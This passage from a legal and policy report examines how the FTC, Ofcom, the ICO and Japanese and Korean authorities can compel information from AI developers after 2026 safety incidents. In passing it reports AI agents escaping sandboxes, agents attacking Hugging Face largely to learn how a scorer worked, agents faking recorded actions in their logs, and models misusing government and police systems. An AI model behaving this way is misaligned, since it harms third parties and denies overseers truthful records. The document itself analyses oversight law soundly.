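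The CIDs followed on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes their contents based on one unnamed person's account. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC later confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies about potential consumer protection violations, but would not comment further.

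On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. This time its spokesperson disclosed the demand on the record and said, without naming the companies, that people at other AI companies had received similar ones (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

| Date | What the FTC confirmed | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
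| 30 September | It was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | It planned to compel testimony and to include METR |
| 14 October | It had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | The length and subjects of the demands, and the plan to send others to third parties |
| 26 October | It had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies | Nothing significant |

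Reports disagree about when the investigation began. An early version of Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says* says FTC chair Andrew Ferguson launched it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The later version says only that he already had concerns about the companies. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, also put the launch before the attack. If so, the attack made the investigation more urgent but was not the original reason for it. According to Inc. Russia, an official told The Wall Street Journal that the need for an investigation became clear in the summer, when the agency noticed AI executives saying in public and in private that their technology could lead to the end of humanity.

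OpenAI promised to work constructively with the FTC, according to Infobae. Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was presenting its share offering to those investors. Infobae reports that the agency did not say which executives it wanted or when they would testify.

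Little has become public since. Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, appeared before the Senate on 1 December as Trump's nominee for commissioner. Godoy (2026), in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, reports that the administration was hurrying to confirm nominees before Democrats took over Congress. When asked at the hearing about Google's AI in schools, Mufarrige said he could not discuss non-public investigations. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI or Anthropic by then.

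States may act sooner than the FTC. 24 Chasa, relaying Reuters, reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its models. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general said that her state had begun a criminal investigation into apparent intrusions by AI agents at banks. The FTC can share material from a CID with state law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential, so that material could help a state win a case even if the FTC never brings one.

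### Safety incidents as unfair or deceptive practices

The FTC's authority comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. No federal statute directs the FTC to police escaped AI agents. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a senior official who said the investigation concerned unfair or deceptive practices and potential harm to consumers.

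A practice is deceptive if a company makes a claim, or leaves something out, in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the company intends to mislead them. Suppose OpenAI had assured business customers that it tested its models in isolated environments. An internal team noticed in late May that agents had used a server to reach the internet, so any such assurance after that could have been misleading. The FTC would need both the marketing and the incident records to make this case, which is presumably why it asked for them together.

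A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false claim. The FTC must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The agency has applied this test to poor cybersecurity. After hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain three times and took the payment details of more than 600,000 guests, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the FTC could sue the chain for inadequate data security.

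Wyndham was hacked, whereas in an AI case the developer's own agents did the hacking. That makes the developer look more responsible than Wyndham, but injured consumers are harder to identify. Hugging Face is a company, and although the agents' break-in involved users' stolen credentials, no large financial loss to those users has come to light. The visa applications and the false police tip mainly affected public authorities. The FTC could argue that future incidents are likely to injure many people, but it would need evidence about particular systems, not just a general fear that AI might one day kill everyone.

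Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and a hack results. According to Infobae, he believes logs showed that the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. This view would simplify the law by treating the agent as a tool and holding the company responsible for using it. But in METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which fits his description poorly. OpenAI's report left out the prompt, so outsiders can't compare the instructions with the attack, but the FTC can demand the prompt.

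The executives' warnings about extinction could support two opposing theories of deception. A company that privately believed its product was dangerous and advertised it as safe might have deceived its customers. But Walker also quotes Ferguson's complaint that AI firms are frightening Americans to build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, in which case the warnings themselves would be misleading. The FTC could seek the same internal messages to test either theory, because both depend on what executives believed. A case about the warnings would be much weaker, because a prediction about the future of humanity is hard to prove false, few people buy a chatbot because of it, and a plea for regulation is political speech with strong constitutional protection.

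The FTC could also have difficulty bringing a case over a research model that no customer has used. It could connect the model to consumers through what the company said about its testing in general, or through people its AI agents harmed. Without either connection, the model's logs might be relevant to the investigation but provide little basis for a case.

Even a successful case would have modest financial consequences at first. ABC News notes that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but the agency can usually seek these only when a company breaks a specific rule or an earlier order. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also removed its main route for recovering consumers' money in court. Cases usually end in a settlement that places the company under a 20-year order. Such an order could require a containment programme, regular outside assessments and reports to the FTC, and each violation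 of it could cost the company more than $50,000.

The FTC would have to write those requirements carefully. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required reasonable data security without specifying what that involved. An order to keep AI agents under reasonable control could fail in the same way. The agency could borrow more specific measures from the federal guidance of October 2026 on control incidents, such as monitored gateways and logs that agents cannot alter unnoticed.

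### The plan to question METR

Reuters listed METR, a non-profit that doesn't develop frontier models, among the "top AI developers" that the FTC intended to question. Curi's source said in October that demands to third-party organisations would come later, and the FTC does not appear to have confirmed sending one to METR.

The FTC usually cannot sue a genuine charity for unfair or deceptive practices, because the FTC Act generally covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. In 1999, however, the Supreme Court let the FTC act against a non-profit association of dentists because the association brought substantial economic benefits to its members, who ran businesses. The computing credits that METR accepted from OpenAI paid for reading OpenAI's transcripts, so they seem a weak basis for treating METR as a business.

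None of this would let METR ignore a CID. The FTC can send one to any person who may have relevant information, and the Act defines "person" to include associations and other legal entities. The FTC can therefore demand information from a charity even when it could not bring a case against that charity. METR's confidentiality agreement with a developer would not excuse it, though METR would probably have to warn the developer, which could then ask the FTC to protect its trade secrets.

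METR could tell the FTC things that OpenAI might not volunteer. The agency could demand the unpublished version of METR's report from either organisation, but METR would also have drafts, notes of its conversations with OpenAI's researchers, and correspondence about what to redact. Those would show whether OpenAI withheld anything that undermined its public claims.

METR's value as an outside investigator depends partly on developers giving it access. If the FTC routinely collected METR's notes, a developer's lawyers would advise showing METR less. The FTC could reduce this effect by asking OpenAI first and then asking METR only for what was still missing.

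### *Media Matters* and claims of retaliation

METR might object that the FTC was punishing it for its views, an argument another non-profit has made with some success. Media Matters for America, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, reported in November 2023 that the social network X was placing major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Advertisers left X, and its owner, Elon Musk, sued the group. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a CID while investigating whether organisations had illegally coordinated advertising boycotts. The agency demanded financial records, communications with other groups, and documents from the litigation with X.

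Media Matters asked a federal court in Washington to block the CID, arguing that the FTC was retaliating against speech protected by the First Amendment. The FTC replied that a CID has no force until a judge enforces it, so the group had suffered no harm and should raise its objections if the agency went to court. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected this argument in August 2025 and issued a preliminary injunction. She accepted that the CID had already led the group to avoid certain stories and made others reluctant to work with it.

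To win a retaliation claim, an organisation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was the reason. The third element is usually the hardest to prove. As evidence, Media Matters could point to the breadth of the demand and to hostile remarks that people hired by Ferguson had made about the organisation. In October 2025 an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction while the FTC appealed. METR could cite these rulings, but they do not settle the law because they were preliminary and based on who was likely to win.

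The dispute shows that *Morton Salt* does not protect every demand that concerns a legitimate subject, because a judge can also examine why the agency sent it. It also shows that a recipient may not have to wait for the FTC to go to court before challenging a demand that is already discouraging people from speaking.

METR would have a harder case than Media Matters, at least against a narrow demand. It examined evidence of the attack that the FTC is investigating, so the agency has an obvious reason to approach it that is unrelated to METR's opinions. METR's case would be stronger if the FTC asked for donor lists, drafts of policy proposals or METR's contacts with other campaigners. Ferguson's remark about the regulatory moat would then help METR argue that the agency disliked what people concerned about AI risk were saying.

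Anthropic has hinted at a similar grievance, warning investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny from the government. Curi thought the demands for its executives' testimony appeared to confirm this. The demands are weak evidence of retaliation so far, because the FTC told Curi that people at other companies had received them too, and because Anthropic had disclosed only weeks earlier that its models had misused real government and police systems. A court would want to know whether the FTC treated OpenAI, which had a more serious incident, more gently, but the agency has not said whether it has demanded testimony from OpenAI's executives.

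The FTC's makeup makes it easier to allege political motives. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that only two of the five seats were filled at the start of December, both by Republicans, and that Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in 2025, giving the White House more control over regulators. Ferguson, who heads the FTC, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which has told developers to report incidents immediately. A developer under FTC investigation that complies is therefore reporting to a group he helps lead.

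## United Kingdom notices, compulsory interviews and criminal offences

The United Kingdom has no law written for frontier developers, but its regulators can summon a company's staff for questioning, and some of the offences that back their demands carry prison sentences. The AI Act provides for neither in the European Commission's dealings with model providers. Each UK regulator may use its powers only for its own subject, which is online safety law for Ofcom, the communications regulator, and data protection law for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In 2026 both investigated how people had used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, including children. An AI agent's escape from a private test is much less closely related to either regulator's work.

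### Ofcom's information notices

The *Online Safety Act 2023* covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and sites that publish pornography. Under section 100, Ofcom can send an information notice for anything it needs for its work under the Act, if the demand is proportionate to how it will use the information. The notice can order a company to "obtain or generate" information, so the company cannot refuse merely because a record does not exist. If a company said it could not reconstruct the timing of its agents' actions, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, it would have to argue that the work of doing so was disproportionate.

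Ofcom can also require a provider, with at least seven days' notice, to let an official watch remotely and in real time how its algorithms work or what happens during a test. For example, it could require staff at the social network X to enter a list of prompts into Grok while an official watched which ones Grok refused. This power is weaker than the model access available under the AI Act, because the provider's own staff would run the test.

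Ofcom can send a notice to any person who appears to have the information, including a supplier or an external evaluator, whereas the Commission can request information under Article 91 of the AI Act only from the model's provider. If a company produces a document that Ofcom can't follow, Ofcom can require a current or former manager to explain it. Under a separate power in section 101, if a child has died, Ofcom can act on a coroner's request to demand details of what the child saw on a service and how the service's algorithms selected that material.

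Ofcom may share information it collects with certain foreign regulators for their online safety work. The government chooses these regulators, and its list includes the European Commission and Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

### Experts, interviews and inspections

When Ofcom suspects a breach, or thinks a provider is at risk of committing one, it can commission a report from a "skilled person", a specialist in the subject. Ofcom can choose the specialist itself or make the provider appoint one that Ofcom has approved. The provider pays in both cases. Everyone who works or used to work for the provider must give the specialist any help the specialist reasonably requires. By contrast, Apollo Research could speak only to the employees OpenAI had selected for its embedded assessment.

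Ofcom can hold compulsory interviews under section 106 once it is investigating a provider. It can summon managers, employees and former employees, and must tell them the subject of the interview and the consequences of not attending. It must send the provider a copy of any notice given to a current employee, but need not do so for a former employee. A person who left after a dispute about safety could therefore give evidence without the provider learning of it from Ofcom.

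The investigation must concern one of the duties listed in the Act, such as assessing the risk of illegal content. The duty to answer an information notice is not on that list. Ofcom therefore could not summon staff solely to find out whether the company had lied in its written answers.

Schedule 12 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets officials authorised by Ofcom enter premises that a provider uses for its service. They don't need a warrant if they give seven days' notice and come at a reasonable hour. Somebody could delete files in that time, so Ofcom would do better to get a warrant if it expected that. With a warrant, officials can also seize material.

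### Offences that can reach a manager

The table lists the main offences in the Act, with the maximum penalty for each after a Crown Court trial or, for interview offences, in a magistrates' court.

| Offence | Section | Specific defence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider does not comply with an information notice | 109(1) | It could not reasonably have complied in time and has since taken all reasonable steps | Fine |
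| A provider gives materially false information, knowingly or recklessly | 109(3) | None | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| A provider encrypts, destroys, alters or suppresses information to keep it from Ofcom | 109(4) and (5) | None | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| A named senior manager does not take all reasonable steps to prevent the provider's non-compliance | 110(2) | The manager had too little time in the role to act, or did not know the provider had named them | Fine |
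| A named senior manager does not take all reasonable steps to prevent false answers, encryption or destruction | 110(4) to (6) | The manager was not in the role at the time, or did not know the provider had named them | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| A person refuses to attend or answer at an interview, or gives false answers | 112(2) and (3) | A reasonable excuse, for a refusal only | Fine |

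A manager can commit the offences in section 110 of the Online Safety Act only if Ofcom's notice required the provider to name a manager. The provider must choose someone who plays a significant role in its compliance with the Act and can ensure that it answers the notice properly, and must inform that person. This gives at least one executive a personal reason to check the answer before it is sent. The manager can go to prison under section 110 only if the company gave false information, or encrypted or destroyed what Ofcom asked for, and not merely because it refused to answer.

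The word "recklessly" could matter a great deal for AI logs. A provider might be reckless if it knew its agents had faked some of their recorded actions, as OpenAI's had, and handed over the transcripts as a true record without checking them, even if none of its staff lied. A provider with no reason to doubt its logs would not commit an offence.

An employee who lies in an interview can only be fined, while a false answer to an information notice can lead to prison. An investigator who doubts what an engineer has said might therefore ask the company, by information notice, to confirm the point in writing.

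Under section 120, prosecutors generally cannot use compelled answers against the person who gave them, except to prove that the answers were false. The protection covers only that person, so an engineer's account of an ignored warning could still be evidence against the employer.

Ofcom can fine a company without prosecuting it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, including for ignoring an information notice. The offences in section 109 apply only to the provider of a regulated service, so a cloud company or an evaluator that ignored a notice would not commit them, though Ofcom could probably still fine it.

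Fines are harder to collect from foreign companies. The Act extends to documents and people outside the United Kingdom, but Ofcom has no officers in California. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring two information notices, plus £100 for each further day of delay. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A large AI developer would find it harder to refuse, because it has British customers and often a London office.

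### The Information Commissioner's notices

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR. It can act against controllers (organisations that decide why and how to use personal data) and processors (organisations that handle the data for a controller). Frontier developers are controllers because they train their models on large amounts of text about identifiable people.

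The ICO can send an information notice for written answers, or an assessment notice to inspect how an organisation handles data. Until recently it had no general power to compel interviews, and under an assessment notice it could question only staff who were willing to talk. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave it that power and two others. Clifford Chance's *What you need to know about the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) explains that the ICO can now also demand specific documents, and can make a company under investigation pay for a report on its own practices. The document power took effect in August 2025 and the report power on 5 February 2026, according to the commencement dates in Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

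The power to issue interview notices also took effect on 5 February. Under section 100 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), the ICO can use this power only if it suspects that a controller or processor has broken data protection law. It can summon anyone who works or has worked for the organisation, or has helped to manage it, to answer questions relevant to the investigation.

A person called to a compulsory interview by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can appeal to a tribunal, normally within 28 days, and does not have to attend until that period has passed or the tribunal has decided the appeal. If the ICO explains why the matter is urgent, it can require attendance after 24 hours. A month's delay could matter after an AI incident, because by then temporary logs may have disappeared and the people on call may have compared their recollections.

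Several restrictions apply. A person does not have to:

- reveal legal advice about data protection, or communications made for data protection proceedings;
- give an answer that would expose them to prosecution, unless the offence is a data protection offence or one of making false statements;
- answer where this would infringe the privileges of Parliament.

The ICO cannot normally use the power to investigate journalism or academic, artistic or literary work, and cannot use it at all when the suspected organisation is a listed security body, such as an intelligence agency. The ICO's rule on self-incrimination gives interviewees more protection than Ofcom's. An engineer who feared prosecution for hacking could refuse to answer the ICO's question, whereas Ofcom could compel an answer to a relevant question, and section 120 would limit how that answer could be used.

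A person who ignores an interview notice can face a civil penalty in the higher of the Act's two bands, in theory up to £17.5 million. A company that ignores one of the ICO's notices can face a penalty of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It is an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in an interview or in reply to an information notice. It is also an offence to destroy, hide or falsify material to keep it from the ICO after receiving an information or assessment notice. A person accused of destroying material has a defence if it would have been destroyed even without the notice, for example because the company deletes such logs every month. These offences are punishable only by a fine. A director who consented to a company's offence, or whose neglect led to it, can also be guilty.

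Data protection law also requires organisations to write an assessment of the dangers and safeguards before they use personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. In 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap, the social media company, had not properly assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot, particularly to children. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap revised the assessment. An AI developer should have similar assessments for each of its main products, and the ICO can demand them.

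### A competition regulator's power to order a test

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can require some of the largest technology companies to run a test and report the result. This power comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and applies to firms that the CMA has designated as having "strategic market status" or is investigating for designation. The CMA can also tell these firms to change how they normally operate a service to see the effect.

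The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google in general search in October 2025. The designation covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not Gemini, its AI assistant. That month the CMA also designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, but it designated neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The CMA could ask Google to test whether its summaries favour its own services. Any such test must serve the CMA's work on digital markets, so it would have no obvious reason to ask whether a model could escape from a sandbox.

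### The investigations of X and xAI

Ofcom's power to investigate Grok depended on whether people used it on X or through the separate app and website offered by xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI. On X, users can address Grok's account in a public post and receive an image in reply.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it a chance to explain how the sexualised images had spread. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it had opened a formal investigation on 12 January, had sent X binding information notices the following week, and would send more. The notices were part of an inquiry into X's own duties. According to Ofcom, the inquiry examined how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content, and how X's moderators had responded.

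Ofcom could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images. The Act does not cover a chatbot if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not apply to an image that one user makes in private, without a web search or a way to share it with other users, unless the image is pornographic. If it is, the service must have age checks. In February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks and continued to "demand answers" from the company.

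The notices produced evidence that, in some circumstances, accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. Ofcom had not been looking for this problem, and X changed its systems after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, says the flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside its questions about X's duties to children, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months into the case, it had not issued a provisional decision, which must come before a fine. It planned another update before the end of the year.

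xAI changed the standalone service without a formal investigation. In January it blocked requests for images of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. It later stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools, and stopped its companion chatbots from holding sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom attributes both sets of changes to its discussions with the company. The January restrictions did not work completely, however. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters had found Grok still producing sexualised images, even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

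The ICO could investigate both X and xAI, because a manipulated picture of a real person is personal data whether or not anyone shares it. It said on 7 January that it had urgently asked them for information, and it opened formal investigations on 3 February. It said it would examine the companies' legal grounds for using the data, their "technical design choices", and the safeguards in Grok's development and deployment (ICO, 2026). These questions go further into a developer's internal safety records than Ofcom's questions to X about moderation.

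The ICO listed information and assessment notices among its powers but has not said which it used in this case. Its power to compel interviews took effect two days after it opened the investigations. The investigations were still open at the end of October, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026), and the ICO had paused its routine supervision of xAI because of them.

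Other European authorities also investigated X over the same images. On 26 January, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its network. It had already ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Ofcom has no general power to issue such an order, although a provider commits an offence if it destroys information required by a notice. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February into whether X had broken EU data protection law.

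In France, prosecutors had been investigating X since 2025 and extended the case to sexualised images generated by Grok. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, the day the ICO announced its investigations, and asked Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to attend voluntary interviews in April. A criminal search lets investigators take the evidence themselves, whereas an information notice relies on the company to collect it. But prosecutors must tie the search to a suspected crime, and a general failure to assess risks may not be a crime.

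### Questions about escaped agents

In October 2026 the ICO addressed the summer's incidents, saying it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about the recent testing and deployment of agents. It also mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. The enquiries could have been ordinary letters or formal notices. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, warned that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

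The announcement accompanied a report on ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had made or promised changes after the ICO scrutinised how they used personal data. They agreed to explain their practices more clearly, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and assess their safeguards more rigorously. The ICO also asked developers and other experts for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents, and will use the answers to write guidance. The ICO can therefore get results from frontier developers by supervision alone, at least on a subject it clearly regulates.

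The ICO's authority over an escaped agent depends on what data the agent accessed. Suppose a developer with a London office is testing an agent that escapes its sandbox and enters a British university's server. If the agent copies student records, the ICO can demand the logs, the instructions and the risk assessment, and can summon the staff who were on call. If it copies only the code for a climate model, the ICO can ask whether the server held personal data, but has little reason to continue once it learns that the agent reached none, even though the sandbox failed in the same way and staff may have ignored the same alert.

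Most records about dangerous capabilities or loss of control are even further from data protection and online safety law.

| Record an investigator might want | Ofcom | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether a chatbot on a social network produces illegal images | Yes | Yes, if they concern images of real people |
| Logs of an agent that copied customers' details | Unlikely, unless the incident involved a regulated service | Yes, if UK data protection law applies |
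| Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon | Only if they bear on illegal content that users might encounter | No, unless the tests raise a data protection issue |
| Tests of whether an unreleased model deceives its monitors | No | Only so far as they bear on the use of personal data |
| The decision to let a test continue after an alert | No, if the test was private | Only if the test put personal data at risk |

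The ICO could stretch some of these limits. Developers train unreleased models on personal data too, so the ICO can ask how they did it. If a finished model contains personal data, a question the ICO's October report addresses, the ICO could argue that testing the model uses that data. It would still have to connect each demand to data protection, and a model's score on a test of biological knowledge has no such connection.

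The police have broader powers to search, but they need to suspect a crime. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic hacking offence requires someone to know that the access is unauthorised, so British prosecutors could face the same difficulty over an escaped agent as Australian prosecutors. The AI Security Institute has the expertise to study an escaped agent, but it needs developers to agree.

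### The promised frontier AI bill

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won the election, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those companies. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he wanted to make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

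No bill followed. Ministers delayed the legislation in 2025, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration, and then suggested a broader law that would also deal with copyright. They justified waiting by arguing that existing regulators know their own sectors and that a hasty law could drive investment elsewhere. Sector knowledge is a good reason to rely on existing regulators when a chatbot mishandles customers' data but, as in Australia, no existing regulator clearly covers an unreleased model that attacks another company's servers.

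Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 2023 to create an AI Authority and require companies that use AI to accept independent audits. The House of Lords passed it, but it lapsed when the 2024 election was called. He reintroduced it in March 2025, but that version did not become law either. The authority would mainly have coordinated existing regulators and identified gaps between them, a weaker role than having the power to investigate a frontier developer.

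Chatbots have received more attention, and in February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. This would deal with Ofcom's difficulty over the standalone Grok service, which Ofcom was still attributing in October to gaps in the Act. The change would probably not cover a model that has no users.

Kyle's plan would not have given investigators much access to internal safety records either, if it had only turned the existing testing agreements into law. Parliament could give them much more access by copying the powers it gave Ofcom in sections 100 to 113 of the Online Safety Act. A frontier AI regulator with those powers could require a developer to create a timeline, send in an expert at the developer's expense, and question the engineers who received an alert. Parliament would first have to define developers' duties,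 because Ofcom can compel an interview only when it is investigating a possible breach of a duty in the Act.

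## Information powers in Japan, South Korea and China

Japan, South Korea and China all have laws written specifically for AI, unlike the United Kingdom. Japan's government can ask a developer questions but cannot punish it for refusing to answer. South Korea's government can demand documents and enter offices when it suspects a breach of certain duties, though the largest fine is about $20,000. Before launching a chatbot in China, a company must disclose much of what the regulator wants to know. There is no public case of any of the three countries using these laws to investigate a dangerous capability or an escaped AI agent.

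### Japan: questions without penalties

The AI Promotion Act of June 2025 is mostly about encouraging research and the use of AI. Three of its articles, in the government's English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), affect what the state can learn from companies:

- **Article 7:** a business that develops or uses AI "must cooperate" with the government's AI measures.
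- **Article 16:** the government collects information on AI in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed citizens' rights, and gives companies guidance and advice.
- **Article 25:** the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, can request materials and explanations from public bodies. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it can also ask anyone else for cooperation.

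Article 25 mentions materials and explanations only in connection with public bodies. For companies, it uses the vaguer term "necessary cooperation" and sets no deadline, right of inspection or penalty. The Act also has no rule on keeping a company's answers confidential, although Japanese civil servants have a general duty to protect secrets. The wording of Article 16 lets the government advise a company that has broken no rule, although Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes guidance under that article as a response to companies that violate their obligations.

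Companies have several reasons to answer anyway. One is that the government may disclose information publicly, as Chambers notes, and an official outline published by Japanese Law Translation lists "announcement" alongside guidance and advice. Japanese ministries have also long relied on administrative guidance, which is formally voluntary. Companies seldom defy it because the same officials may later decide on their licences, subsidies or contracts. The government must also review the Act and make any necessary changes, so ignoring requests would strengthen the case for a stricter law.

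Other Japanese laws do carry penalties. The Personal Information Protection Commission can require a company to report on how it handles personal data, and refusing is an offence, though the maximum fine is only 500,000 yen. In June 2023 the commission formally warned OpenAI about collecting sensitive data without consent.

Japan's government has pressed foreign AI companies at least twice since the AI Promotion Act was passed. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyrights after the company's video generator, Sora 2, produced clips of well-known anime characters. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, suggested the government could use the Act if OpenAI did not comply voluntarily. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop Grok from creating sexualised images of real people, and the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider all options, including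 legal measures, if nothing changed. xAI restricted such images that month, but several other governments were also pressing it, so it is unclear how much Japan's request contributed.

In both cases the government wanted a company to change a product whose faults anyone could see. A request for internal safety records would be a harder test of voluntary cooperation, because the government would not know what the company had left out.

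### South Korea: demands after a suspected breach

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 40 lets the ministry investigate when it learns of a possible violation or receives a report or complaint about one. Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause* reports that the ministry added this article at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024 and that lawmakers dealt with it in a single day, which led to complaints of haste.

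The ministry cannot use Article 40 for general questions about a company's safety. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the suspected violation must concern one of these duties:

- labelling AI-generated content, including deepfakes;
- managing the risks of the most powerful AI systems and reporting on them to the ministry;
- keeping "high-impact" AI safe and reliable, meaning AI used in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending.

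If the ministry has grounds, it can compel a company to submit data, and it can inspect the company's premises and examine business records and operational documents there, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that a draft of the implementing decree would have let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had sufficient evidence or the complaint was unjustified.

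The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, whereas the EU can fine even a small model provider up to €15 million. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the ministry can fine a company only for ignoring a corrective order. But Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) and DLA Piper also list failing to tell users in advance that a service uses AI and failing to appoint a local representative.

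Neither law firm's list includes refusing to give investigators documents. If the Act requires a company to submit the missing document, the ministry might be able to treat the failure to submit it as a violation, order the company to correct it, and fine the company for disobeying the order. It could not do this for an engineer's messages or a raw test log, because no article requires a company to submit them. The Act contains a criminal offence, but it applies to people who leak secrets they learned while serving on the national AI committee, not to companies that withhold information.

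### Korea's duties for the most powerful models

Article 32 is the part of the Act closest to the American and European rules for frontier developers. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out three conditions, all of which must apply:

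- training used at least 10^26 operations;
- the system uses cutting-edge technology;
- it is likely to have a widespread and significant effect on fundamental rights.

The first condition is almost identical to the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, but the other two let a company argue that it is exempt. The Korea Herald reported in January that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Later in the year, Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models above the same computing threshold, so the ministry either was relying on the other two conditions or lacked information about how foreign companies had trained their models. It could not easily have checked, since developers seldom publish how much computing they use in training.

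The calculation is also difficult because the Act regulates AI systems, which may combine several models. Jeong Ju-yeon of the Startup Alliance, an industry group, said that companies could hardly measure cumulative computation for a whole system and that the law should apply the threshold to individual models (ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 시행 보름 앞으로…업계 '준비 부족' 토로*). In March the ministry began considering whether to replace the threshold with a test of actual risk (ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법…배포자·딥페이크·안전성 등 '수술대'*). The ministry had already said that reaching 10^26 operations would take tens of thousands of graphics processors several months, and that the threshold covered no Korean company in practice.

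A risk-based criterion could cover a dangerous model that took less computing power to train. But the ministry would first need test results to know that the model was dangerous.

### A year without routine investigations

The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, so routine enforcement will not start before 22 January 2027. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. An escaped agent that copied a company's code would probably not fall under this exception. No investigation under Article 40 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

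The delay gives companies time to prepare, and the ministry runs a help desk to answer their questions. The delay also means the ministry missed the chance to practise on the incidents of summer 2026, when the European Commission was sending its first requests.

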